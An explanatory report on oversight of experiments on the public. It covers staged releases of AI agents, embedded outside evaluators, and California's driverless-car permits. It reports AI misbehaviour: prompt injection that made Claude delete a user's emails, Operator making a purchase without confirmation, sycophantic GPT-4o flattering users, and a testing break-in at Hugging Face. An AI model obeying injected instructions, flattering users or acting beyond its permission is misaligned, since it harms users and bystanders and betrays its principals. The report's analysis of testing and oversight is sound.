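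In 2013, before the Facebook paper appeared, Calo proposed that companies set up "consumer subject review boards". These committees of employees with varied training, loosely modelled on university ethics boards, would review research on customers before it began. They would ask, among other things, whether the company was using what it knew about people to take advantage of them. Calo presented this as a thought experiment, and it has mostly remained one. The Obama administration's 2015 draft privacy bill included a related idea, privacy review boards approved by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. Congress did not enact the bill.

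Meyer was sympathetic to company boards but thought that one made up entirely of insiders would lack an important strength of university boards, which include a member from outside the institution. Meyer also suggested testing several kinds of company board against one another, and against having no board, to see which worked best, but did not expect anyone to do it.

In October 2014 Facebook announced an internal review process. A panel of senior researchers and staff from its engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams would look more closely at research on particular groups, such as people of a certain age, and on deeply personal matters such as emotions. Two employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, described the system in a law journal in 2016. Managers handled routine proposals and referred difficult ones to a wider group, which is a sensible way to cope with thousands of tests.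 But Facebook was reviewing itself under rules it could change at will, and it did not publish the decisions, so outsiders could not tell how often the process had stopped or altered a test.

The Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) bill would have made some of these practices compulsory. Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced it in April 2019. It would have barred online services with more than 100 million monthly users from dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without each user's informed consent. The companies would also have had to set up independent review boards and regularly disclose experiments meant to increase engagement or sales. The senators reintroduced the bill in 2021 and 2023, but Congress never passed it.

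The bill went further than Meyer would probably have wanted, since requiring informed consent for every behavioural test would rule out some low-risk comparisons that work only if people do not know about them. It also would not have covered the booking agent, because a company with one million users is far below the threshold, and it is debatable whether a test of how well software reserves tables is a psychological experiment. Even a company above the threshold would have needed consent only from its users, so it could have kept phoning restaurants without their consent.

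## How do AI companies stage the release of agents, and who checks each stage?

AI companies usually release an agent in steps, first to their own staff and a few outside testers, and later to the general public. The company decides when to take each step, and the plans that OpenAI and Anthropic have published seldom state what result would make the companies stop. In late 2026 both companies let outside assessors work inside their offices. The assessors report what they find, but the companies still decide what to release.

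### The usual stages

Staged release is older than AI agents. In 2019, OpenAI published GPT-2, an early text generator, in four sizes over about nine months, smallest first. Anyone could download each version, so the stages limited only how powerful the public model was. With agents, companies mostly limit the number of users instead, giving a nearly finished product to a few people and then admitting more.

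The table combines what OpenAI and Anthropic have described for several releases. Not every agent goes through every stage.

| Stage | Who is exposed | What the company measures | What could stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff, and anyone the agent reaches while working for them | Errors on sample tasks, dangerous abilities | A score above the company's limit for severe risks |
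| Outside evaluators | Testers, often working on mock websites | Ways round the safeguards | A serious weakness that the company cannot fix |
| Small preview | Selected users, and the people their agents contact | Attacks, mistakes, feedback | The company's judgement that the agent is not ready for more users |
| Percentage rollout | A random share of customers, and the people their agents contact | Ratings, preferences, patterns of use | Worse results than the current version gets |
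| General release | Everyone | Misuse, complaints, patterns of use | Withdrawal of the new version |

Agents can put strangers at risk before customers have them, although the order of the stages suggests otherwise. The incidents of 2026 began in internal tests and government evaluations. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing so late could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because it happened much earlier in development.

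### Operator and ChatGPT agent

Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, used a web browser by viewing the screen and moving a cursor. Staff first tested it without safeguards, with instructions to intervene before it did real harm. OpenAI then added some safeguards and gave it to outside testers in twenty countries. OpenAI advised these testers to avoid tasks that could cause damage, so in some cases they built mock websites and emails to demonstrate an attack.

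OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) acknowledges that, because of this limit, the testers may have missed the worst real-world risks. The company gave this as a reason to start with a small group of users and watch them closely. The limit protected strangers from the testers, but it left customers and the people their agents dealt with to discover some of the risks.

Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which users could have reversed within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, and included an email sent to the wrong person and a medicine reminder set for the wrong date. With a sample of only 100 tasks, the true rate of these more serious errors could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%.

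The main remedy was to have Operator ask the user before it completed an action such as a purchase. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If that reduction applied evenly, roughly one task in 200 would still end in a mistake that was hard to fix. This safeguard failed when Operator bought the $31 eggs without asking.

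Under its framework at the time, OpenAI could not deploy a model that still scored above "medium", after safeguards, on severe risks such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. Operator met that standard. OpenAI set no comparable limit for everyday mistakes, so an outsider cannot tell whether 20 errors in 100 tasks, or 50, would have delayed the launch.

In July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator with other tools in ChatGPT agent and offered it to a wider audience. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent asked for confirmation 91% of the time, about as often as the two versions of Operator on the same test. OpenAI says the test understates the true rate. The agent did much better where mistakes matter most, and asked before every financial transaction in the test. But OpenAI widened access even though the agent refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as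 transfers between accounts, only 89% of the time, compared with 92% and 98% for the two Operator versions.

OpenAI also launched ChatGPT agent with some features turned off. It disabled ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, which an attacker might have tried to steal, and restricted what the agent could download while running code. It said it might revisit both decisions. A company can therefore add features in stages, as well as users, although customers may not notice when a restriction ends.

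### Claude for Chrome

In August 2025, Anthropic limited its pilot of a browser agent, a Chrome extension, to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, who joined through a waiting list. The company wanted people who were comfortable with an agent acting for them and whose computers did not run anything safety-critical.

The main danger Anthropic studied was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email so that the agent follows them instead of the user's. In one test, a fake security message led Claude to delete the user's emails. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that 23.6% of attacks succeeded without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them, across 123 test cases. Anthropic wanted to get the rate "much closer to zero" before releasing the extension more widely, but it did not give a target figure.

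The programmer Simon Willison called even the lower rate, 11.2%, "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that it made sense to release such agents without complete protection. The figure is a little less alarming than it looks, because Anthropic measured it under deliberate attack, not ordinary browsing, and in a non-default mode where Claude acts without asking permission for most steps. Still, Anthropic was testing the agent with 1,000 people while it knew of attacks that could hijack it.

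After making the model more resistant to attack, Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on the Max plan. According to its help page, attacks succeed less than 0.08% of the time against a later version running on the Opus 4.8 model. That figure comes from a different set of attacks than the earlier one, so the improvement may be smaller than it appears from comparing the two.

Anthropic has loosened some restrictions since the pilot. The pilot blocked financial websites, but Claude can now visit them with the user's permission. Letting Claude act without most confirmations was an experimental option in the pilot. Automatic approval is now the default in at least one interface, the side panel of Anthropic's Cowork product, where software screens the actions instead of the user confirming them. A staged rollout should work this way if the tests are good, because the agent gets more freedom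 as it becomes safer. But users and outsiders have to trust the company's choice of tests.

The table compares the three launches.

| Release | First users | Tasks or sites off limits | Published failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | A small group of unstated size | Bank transactions, share dealing, high-stakes decisions | Missed 8% of the confirmations it should have requested |
| ChatGPT agent | A wider group than Operator's | Account transfers, gambling, regulated goods | Missed 9% of confirmations, but none for financial transactions |
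| Claude for Chrome | 1,000 subscribers | Financial, adult and pirated-content sites | 11.2% of deliberate attacks succeeded |

Companies were still using limited previews in 2026. OpenAI opened one for its three GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, according to NeuralTrust, a security vendor. The vendor notes that many of the safeguards run on OpenAI's servers, so a firm that builds an agent on one of these models has to recreate equivalent protection. A careful rollout by OpenAI therefore does not guarantee that its customers will stage their own releases. A hotel chain could take a model that has passed through every stage, connect it to its telephones and start calling guests immediately.

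### Bystanders in the release plans

OpenAI considered people other than the user. When it sorted Operator's tasks by risk, it counted possible harm "to the user or others". Its rules forbid using Operator to send spam, impersonate people without consent or mislead others about how much they are dealing with an agent. ChatGPT agent is supposed to refuse requests to find private information about someone, and it did so in 98.5% of tests.

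These measures protect outsiders mainly from users with bad intentions, and much less from mistakes made by an honest user's agent. OpenAI did not publish a separate rate for Operator's mistakes that harmed people other than the user, though one of the five more serious errors, the misdirected email, clearly reached somebody else. It also did not say what rate of such mistakes would stop the rollout. Anthropic's announcement of the Chrome pilot is about protecting users and does not discuss harm to bystanders.

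Confirmation steps protect bystanders only when their interests match the user's. A user will probably stop an email that is about to go to the wrong person. But if a booking agent asks whether to reserve two tables and cancel one later, the user has every reason to say yes, so the confirmation step doesn't protect the restaurant.

Bystanders also have no obvious way to influence the next stage of a release. Anthropic asked pilot users for feedback, and OpenAI planned to use feedback from its early users. Neither company's document describes a way for people who receive an agent's message to report a problem, though the companies may accept such complaints elsewhere.

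### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It was a chatbot rather than an agent, but the update had gone through a staged release with checks much like those in the first table.

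OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions without real users, generally looked good. A small A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version.

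A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. One change in the update was to reward the model during training for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test then relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please people would score well however many took part.

OpenAI had also tested many adjustments separately before combining them. Each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. This matters for agents too, because a company may change the model, its tools and its instructions in the same release.

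The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from users' reactions and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and finished roughly five days after the rollout began.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looks good and the only evidence against the model is an expert's impression. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some releases, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI still decides whether an expert's impression is serious enough to stop a launch.

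Five days is fast for withdrawing a product used by half a billion people, but the same delay could do more harm with an agent. Suppose a booking agent has reached all of its company's million users, each making three contacts a day, and a fault goes uncorrected for two days, about as long as GPT-4o's did after its rollout was complete. If the fault spoiled one in a thousand of those six million contacts, it would affect 6,000 people or businesses. Restoring the old version would prevent further errors, but it would not compensate restaurants that had already kept tables empty for mistaken bookings.

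### The case for learning from real use

OpenAI releases a system early, observes how people use it and improves it before widening access, an approach it calls iterative deployment. The main argument for this is that no laboratory can anticipate what will happen after release. Users of OpenAI's Operator agent might give it tasks nobody had thought of, and attackers would invent new tricks. Anthropic made the same argument for its Chrome pilot, adding that other browser agents were already appearing and that developers needed to solve the security problems soon. A broader version of the argument is that society also needs experience with limited systems before more powerful ones arrive.

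The GPT-4o episode gives this argument some support, because real use exposed a fault that the offline tests had missed. OpenAI also said it had learned from the episode how many people relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. A company that tested the model only internally might have kept testing it for the wrong things.

But the small test missed the fault, so the whole public encountered it. Chatbot users could at least complain or leave. With an agent, bystanders share the risk but have no say in whether the company moves to the next stage. Anthropic described browser agents as "inevitable", which may be right, but a company that releases one helps bring that about.

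The rarer a fault is, the more real use a company needs to find it. A preview with 1,000 users who each make three contacts a day produces 3,000 contacts a day. If a fault affects one contact in a thousand, there is about a 95% chance that it will appear on the first day, and releasing the agent to a million people would help little in finding a fault that common. If a fault affects one contact in a million, a preview with 10,000 users would need about 100 days at the same rate of use to have the same chance of finding it. The need to find faults through iterative deployment is therefore a good reason for small previews, but a reason for wider ones mainly when the remaining faults are rare.

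All this depends on the company noticing the fault when it occurs. If the company records only its users' ratings, it cannot justify risks to bystanders by arguing that real use is the only way to learn.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside experts have tested some models before release for years. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same and give the evaluators employee-level access.

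Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving such access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that reviewed its security incidents. The team's six members have company equipment and a workspace, and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive details from their reports but cannot veto publication.

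METR used its freedom to disagree in November, when it reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from AI systems that do AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A company assessing its own models would have had little reason to publish that doubt.

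Outside reviewers cannot always publish the evidence behind their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to rely on its description of the redacted evidence.

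OpenAI's arrangements, which it announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. They involve four organisations:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, to examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards.
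- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers to monitor and correct training.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they may see anything beyond the agreed material. It can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the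 information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The assessors secured some protection against being used for publicity. Apollo and Transluce can explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will list the access it asked for and did not get. Transluce also accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture offers similar protection, because each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years and Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators and no standard for what they should see.

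Transluce's published terms give it no power to stop a release. If it disagrees with OpenAI, it can go to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its full, unredacted report. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a launch over safety concerns, so an assessor's warning could lead to a delay, but only if the committee agreed. Anthropic likewise says that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility, whatever its evaluators report.

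The assessors also do little work on the later stages of a rollout. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". That is a reasonable place to start, given where the Hugging Face break-in began, but nobody in the programme is assigned to check how a released agent treats the people it telephones. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which has itself been affected by a test, about Hugging Face becoming an evaluator.

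## How does California control the testing of driverless cars?

A company needs California's permission at each stage of putting driverless cars on the state's roads, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves when an agent is ready for more users. The company needs one permit to test with a person in the driver's seat, another to test with nobody there, and a third to deploy the cars commercially. California relies on notice to local authorities, plans for emergency crews and public permits instead of asking other people on the road for their consent.

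### The three permits

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues all three permits. Its current rules date from April 2026 and appear in *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. The table gives the main requirements for an ordinary car that will eventually carry passengers without a driver.

| Permit | What the company must show | Who must be told | What it may charge for |
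|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Trained drivers with good records, $5 million to cover damages, earlier tests in controlled conditions, a safety case | The DMV | No passenger fares |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 autonomous miles with a safety driver, a report on failures and crashes, a safety case, a link to remote staff | The DMV, local authorities, police and other first responders | No passenger fares |
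| Deployment | 50,000 autonomous miles without a driver, a safety case, enough testing to satisfy the DMV that the risk is not unreasonable | The same bodies, and the public at least 30 days before approval | Rides, subject to separate rules on passenger services |

A safety driver sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and the system, and takes over at once if something goes wrong. The driver must have held a licence for three years, must not have caused a crash that injured or killed anyone, and must not have been convicted of drink- or drug-driving in the past ten years.

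A safety case is the company's structured argument, supported by evidence, that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk. It covers such things as software testing, cybersecurity and what the company will do after a crash. The DMV may ask outside experts to help review it.

The company must drive the required miles throughout the car's operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. Miles driven only on quiet suburban streets would not qualify a car for downtown San Francisco at night. Trucks and other vehicles over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) need 500,000 miles at each stage, up to 400,000 of them outside California. The law firm Covington puts the total before driverless deployment at a minimum of 100,000 miles for a light vehicle and a million for a heavy one.

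Even 50,000 miles without a crash is weak evidence that a car is safe. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, dividing the distance by three, it gives 95% confidence only that the car crashes less than about once every 17,000 miles, which many Americans drive in little more than a year. The requirement can identify a car that fails often, but it can easily miss one with rare, severe failures.

The rules also set no maximum number of crashes or failures for those miles. Similarly, the AI companies' release plans seldom state what result would stop a rollout. But in California the DMV judges the results and can refuse the next permit.

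A company needs new approval for seven kinds of change to a driverless test, including a new area, a different type of road, longer hours and a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher. A new version of the driving software is not on the list, although it could change how the car behaves on every road. To apply for approval, the maker of an ordinary car must have covered at least 25,000 test miles.

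Test cars may carry members of the public, but only free of charge. This gives companies a commercial reason to reach deployment quickly, though it also stops them from selling rides in cars they are still testing. The ban covers only passengers, and the new rules proposed by California DMV (2025) would let companies take payment for carrying goods during tests.

### From the 2012 statute to the 2026 rules

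California's legislature passed a law in 2012 that allowed companies to test autonomous vehicles on public roads and required the DMV to write the safety rules. The DMV's first rules, in 2014, covered testing with a safety driver. In April 2018 it added permits for driverless testing and for deployment, and in 2019 it made light delivery trucks eligible for both.

The 2018 rules had separate permits but did not require companies to drive a minimum number of test miles before moving from one to the next. They also banned the heaviest driverless vehicles from the road. By 2025 companies were testing driverless trucks in Texas, Arizona and Arkansas, and California was the only state that explicitly banned them. The state's politicians disagreed about keeping the ban. According to Mishra (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2023 that would have prevented heavy driverless trucks from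 operating, and the DMV then worked on rules to allow them.

The DMV published draft rules in August 2024, held a public hearing in June 2025, revised the text twice and adopted it on 28 April 2026. The new rules tightened the requirements for cars and lifted the ban on trucks.

Few companies progress beyond testing with a driver. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, reports that 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58. Six have received permission to test without a driver, and three to deploy without one.

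### What stands in for consent

Passengers choose to ride in a driverless car, and during tests the company must tell them what personal information it collects. Cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers don't choose to take part in the test, and they can avoid it only by staying off the road.

Before driverless testing begins, the company must send local authorities a written notice listing the roads the cars will use, the start date, the days and hours of testing, the number of vehicles and a person to contact. The authorities do not have to agree. The company does not have to consult residents either, although American researchers must do so before an emergency medical trial without consent. The company does not have to notify local authorities about tests with a safety driver.

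The company must also write a plan that tells police, firefighters and ambulance crews how to approach a driverless car, switch it off and move it. When traffic signals failed during a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, cars belonging to Waymo, the city's main robotaxi company, made 1,593 stops that each lasted at least two minutes. Emergency dispatchers phoned the company 31 times to have cars moved, and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

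Local emergency officials can also order driverless cars out of an area. The company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes and can lose its permit if its cars don't comply, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). This is the closest the rules come to letting someone refuse on the public's behalf, but it applies only during an emergency.

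Police have gained a way to report bad driving as well. In September 2025 officers in San Bruno saw a driverless car make an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver, according to Rodriguez (2026), in *Driverless cars can now get citations*. Since 1 July 2026 an officer has been able to issue the company with a notice of noncompliance. (The Assembly's paper gives the starting date as 1 January, but the adopted regulation and Covington both give 1 July.)

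These notices carry no set fine, though news reports called them tickets. The company must forward each one to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. After a traffic stop, the officer can leave the notice in the car, so the DMV depends on the company to report its own violation. Phil Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Rodriguez that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a large company. He thinks what happens after the notice matters more.

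Bystanders may not know when a car is driving itself. An earlier draft of the rules required an indicator that emergency workers could read from outside the vehicle. The DMV accepted industry arguments against it and kept only a light inside the cabin. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, objected that the change would "increase hazards" to emergency workers.

A University of California, Berkeley survey cited in the Assembly's paper found that 72.5% of people who rode in the cars trusted their safety, compared with 51% of San Francisco's pedestrians and cyclists and 47% of other drivers. People who distrust driverless cars presumably avoid riding in them, so riding may not be what creates the trust. Still, about half of the people who had no choice about sharing the street did not say they trusted the cars.

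### Cruise in San Francisco

San Francisco's officials raised concerns long before the crash that ended Cruise's driverless service. In January 2023 the county's transportation authority asked the California Public Utilities Commission, which separately regulates robotaxi services, to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city. The authority cited emergency calls about driverless cars that had stopped in traffic, some for minutes and others for hours. It thought the known cases were probably a fraction of the total, because many stops happened late at night, when few people were around to notice.

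The city could object, but state agencies made the decision. In August 2023 the commission voted to let Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, expand. Within days Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine. Mission Local (2023) reported that in another incident several of them boxed in a garbage truck and kept it from reversing.

On 18 August the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, according to SFist (2023).

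On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw the pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit the pedestrian and stopped. The car then started moving again, apparently to pull over, and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw at that meeting ended with the car's first stop. It said it had learned about the dragging from another government agency and had received the full recording only on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. In January 2024, a law firm that Cruise had hired to investigate reported that staff had tried to play the whole video but that a poor internet connection had probably hampered them. The firm also found that the staff had not told the officials about the dragging and had relied on the video to reveal it.

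On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued ruling in DMV investigation into Cruise LLC*. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, according to the DMV's statement, published by Government Fleet, so it went back to the first stage. The statement calls the action a suspension and says Cruise had been told how to apply to get the permits back, although the Assembly's paper says the DMV "revoked" the permission. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver, and General Motors later stopped funding its robotaxi business.

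A human driver caused the first collision, and a permit system could not have prevented that. But the DMV needed a full account of what the Cruise car did next to judge whether the rest of the fleet was safe. The DMV suspended the permits 22 days after the crash, and for the first 11 of those days it did not have the full recording. A regulator that depends on a company's evidence can be slow to act even when it has the power to stop a test immediately.

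### Why the DMV wanted smaller penalties

In August 2023 the DMV's only formal penalties were suspending or revoking a permit, so it could halve Cruise's fleet only because Cruise agreed. If Cruise had refused, the DMV would have had to take every driverless Cruise car off the road or leave them all running.

The 2026 rules let the DMV impose smaller penalties without the company's agreement. It can now:

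- reduce the number of cars in all or part of the area where they operate;
- restrict the area, the types of road or the weather in which they drive;
- shorten their hours;
- require a test driver or other support staff in the car.

If the cars pose an imminent hazard, the DMV can apply these limits at once. To get them lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has fixed the problem.

Smaller penalties should make it easier for the DMV to act early, because it has rarely used the large ones. As of June 2026, it had taken formal action against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai, according to the Assembly's paper. In October 2021, a driverless Pony.ai car hit a road divider and a traffic sign less than 2.5 seconds after its driving system shut down. Because of tiny rounding errors, a diagnostic check could wrongly indicate that the car was in the wrong place. The DMV withdrew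 the company's driverless permit, but by late 2022 it had let the company's cars back on the road with safety drivers. The fault affected three cars, and a similar one might now lead to a restriction rather than the loss of a permit.

The DMV might only restrict a permit when it should suspend it. But the deployment rules let the DMV suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information, so a company in Cruise's position could still lose its permit outright.

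### Arizona and the death of Elaine Herzberg

Arizona used looser rules to attract companies. Its governor issued an order in 2015 to encourage testing, and the state did not require a special permit for a car with a safety driver. In December 2016 Uber started a self-driving service in San Francisco without California's testing permit, arguing that it did not need one because a person was monitoring each car. The DMV cancelled the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona.

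On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, concluded in 2019 that the driver's inattention was the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

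California's rules might have made such a crash less likely, since they required a permit, a training programme for safety drivers and checks on their records. But a trained driver with a clean record can still look at a phone, and in 2018 California did not require a safety case, which might have exposed Uber's weak procedures. One death is too little evidence to compare the two states, especially as Cruise held every necessary permit when its car dragged a pedestrian. The Uber crash does show that a human supervisor gives bystanders little protection if nobody checks that the supervisor is paying attention.

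California's rules for driverless testing took effect on 2 April 2018, 15 days after Herzberg's death.

### The industry's objections

Companies objected that several of the 2026 requirements were too broad or too burdensome. They said the safety case went further than the industry's own standards, and they worried that outside reviewers might leak confidential information. The DMV rejected the complaint about breadth and said contracts would keep the reviewers from disclosing secrets.

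The California DMV gave way on other points. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that truck companies will not have to submit every route they plan to use, because the lists would be hard to maintain as fleets grew. Testing permits will still last two years, as the industry wanted. The DMV also replaced reports of disengagements (switches out of autonomous mode) with reports on system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking.

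When the DMV proposed the rules in 2025, it estimated that the new reports would cost manufacturers $5.8 million to introduce and $6.8 million a year after that. The yearly cost would be about $220,000 per company if the 31 companies then testing with drivers shared it equally.

The more serious objection is that delay can lead to more deaths if driverless cars are safer than human drivers. About 40,000 people die on American roads every year. But the mileage requirement hardly delays a large company. Waymo averaged about 61,000 miles a day in California from the start of 2023 to September 2025, and a company driving at that rate could cover the required 50,000 miles in less than a day. A start-up with five cars that each drive 100 miles a day would need 100 days. The requirement may therefore protect established companies from competition more than it slows the technology.

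Repeated approvals could be a greater burden. Covington warns that companies may have to allow extra time for approvals when they make operational or technical changes. It also thinks some of the design requirements may conflict with federal authority over vehicle safety.

Truck developers were more welcoming, since the rules opened a market to them. Kodiak Robotics said the rules provided regulatory clarity, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The California Teamsters, a union, threatened legal action against the rules.

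### The safety record

Companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The Assembly's paper, written for a hearing in June 2026, gives these national figures from its data:

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Crashes reported in the previous 12 months | 927 |
| Crashes with injuries since 2021 | 218 |
| Of those, crashes with minor injuries | 183 |
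| Of those, crashes with serious injuries | 7 |
| Deaths since 2021 | 2 |

Two deaths in about five years is a low number, but the cars drive far less than people do. Calculating a death rate would require the distance that all companies drove nationwide. The paper gives only Californian distances, including 61.5 million miles for Waymo from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. Dividing the national deaths by those miles would overstate the rate.

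The totals do not show who was at fault either. Of the crashes that companies reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, 58% were rear-end collisions. In many of them, another driver probably ran into the back of the autonomous car, but an autonomous car can cause such a crash by braking hard for no good reason. NHTSA investigated Cruise for such braking in 2023 and closed the case in 2024, after the company corrected its software.

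Crash figures also leave out much of what San Francisco complained about, such as cars blocking fire engines without hitting them. They also exclude the Waymo cars that stopped during the blackout. Before the 2026 rules, the DMV learned of such stoppages only from social media and news reports.

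## What did disengagement reports measure, and why were they dropped?

For more than a decade, companies testing driverless cars in California had to report how often a failure or a safety concern ended a car's self-driving. The number of these disengagements depended heavily on where a company drove and how readily its safety drivers took over, so it was a poor guide to how dangerous the cars were. In April 2026 the DMV replaced the reports with data on system failures, stranded cars and hard braking.

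### What counted as a disengagement

Under the old definition in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. In a car without a driver, a switch counted if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required someone to deactivate the technology. Switching the system off at the end of a shift did not count. On a strict reading, neither did taking over out of caution when the car would have driven safely without intervention.

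By 1 January each year, a company had to file a report covering the 12 months to the end of November. For each disengagement, the company gave the type of road, whether a driver was on board, and who or what had ended the self-driving (the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger). It also had to describe the cause in language a non-technical person could follow. The report also listed how many miles each car had driven itself each month.

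The last of these reports cover December 2024 to November 2025, when companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), companies did not have to include:

- driving under a deployment permit;
- tests in simulation;
- tests on private roads or in other states;
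- tests of systems below Level 3, the lowest level on the industry's scale at which the car does all the driving for at least part of a journey.

Because deployed cars were exempt, the reports left out a great deal of driving, probably including most of the 61.5 million miles Waymo drove in California from 2023 to September 2025. A company's cars dropped out of the reports just as they began to carry paying passengers. A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session would have extended the reports to deployed cars from July 2025, but the DMV still listed those cars as exempt in February 2026.

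The definition also suited driverless tests badly. Of the 9 million test miles, 4.192 million were driven with nobody in the driver's seat, according to the California State Assembly's background paper. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) notes that a driverless car can get stuck in the road while its driving system is still engaged. Such a car could block a street for an hour without a disengagement.

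### Why miles per disengagement misleads

Reporters and campaigners usually divided each company's miles by its disengagements and ranked the results. Suppose firm A tests in quiet suburbs and firm B in a dense city centre. A reader could have worked out the first three rows of this table from the firms' reports. The other rows are invented to show what the reports left out.

| | Firm A, suburbs | Firm B, city centre |
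|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Disengagements | 10 | 100 |
| Miles per disengagement | 10,000 | 1,000 |
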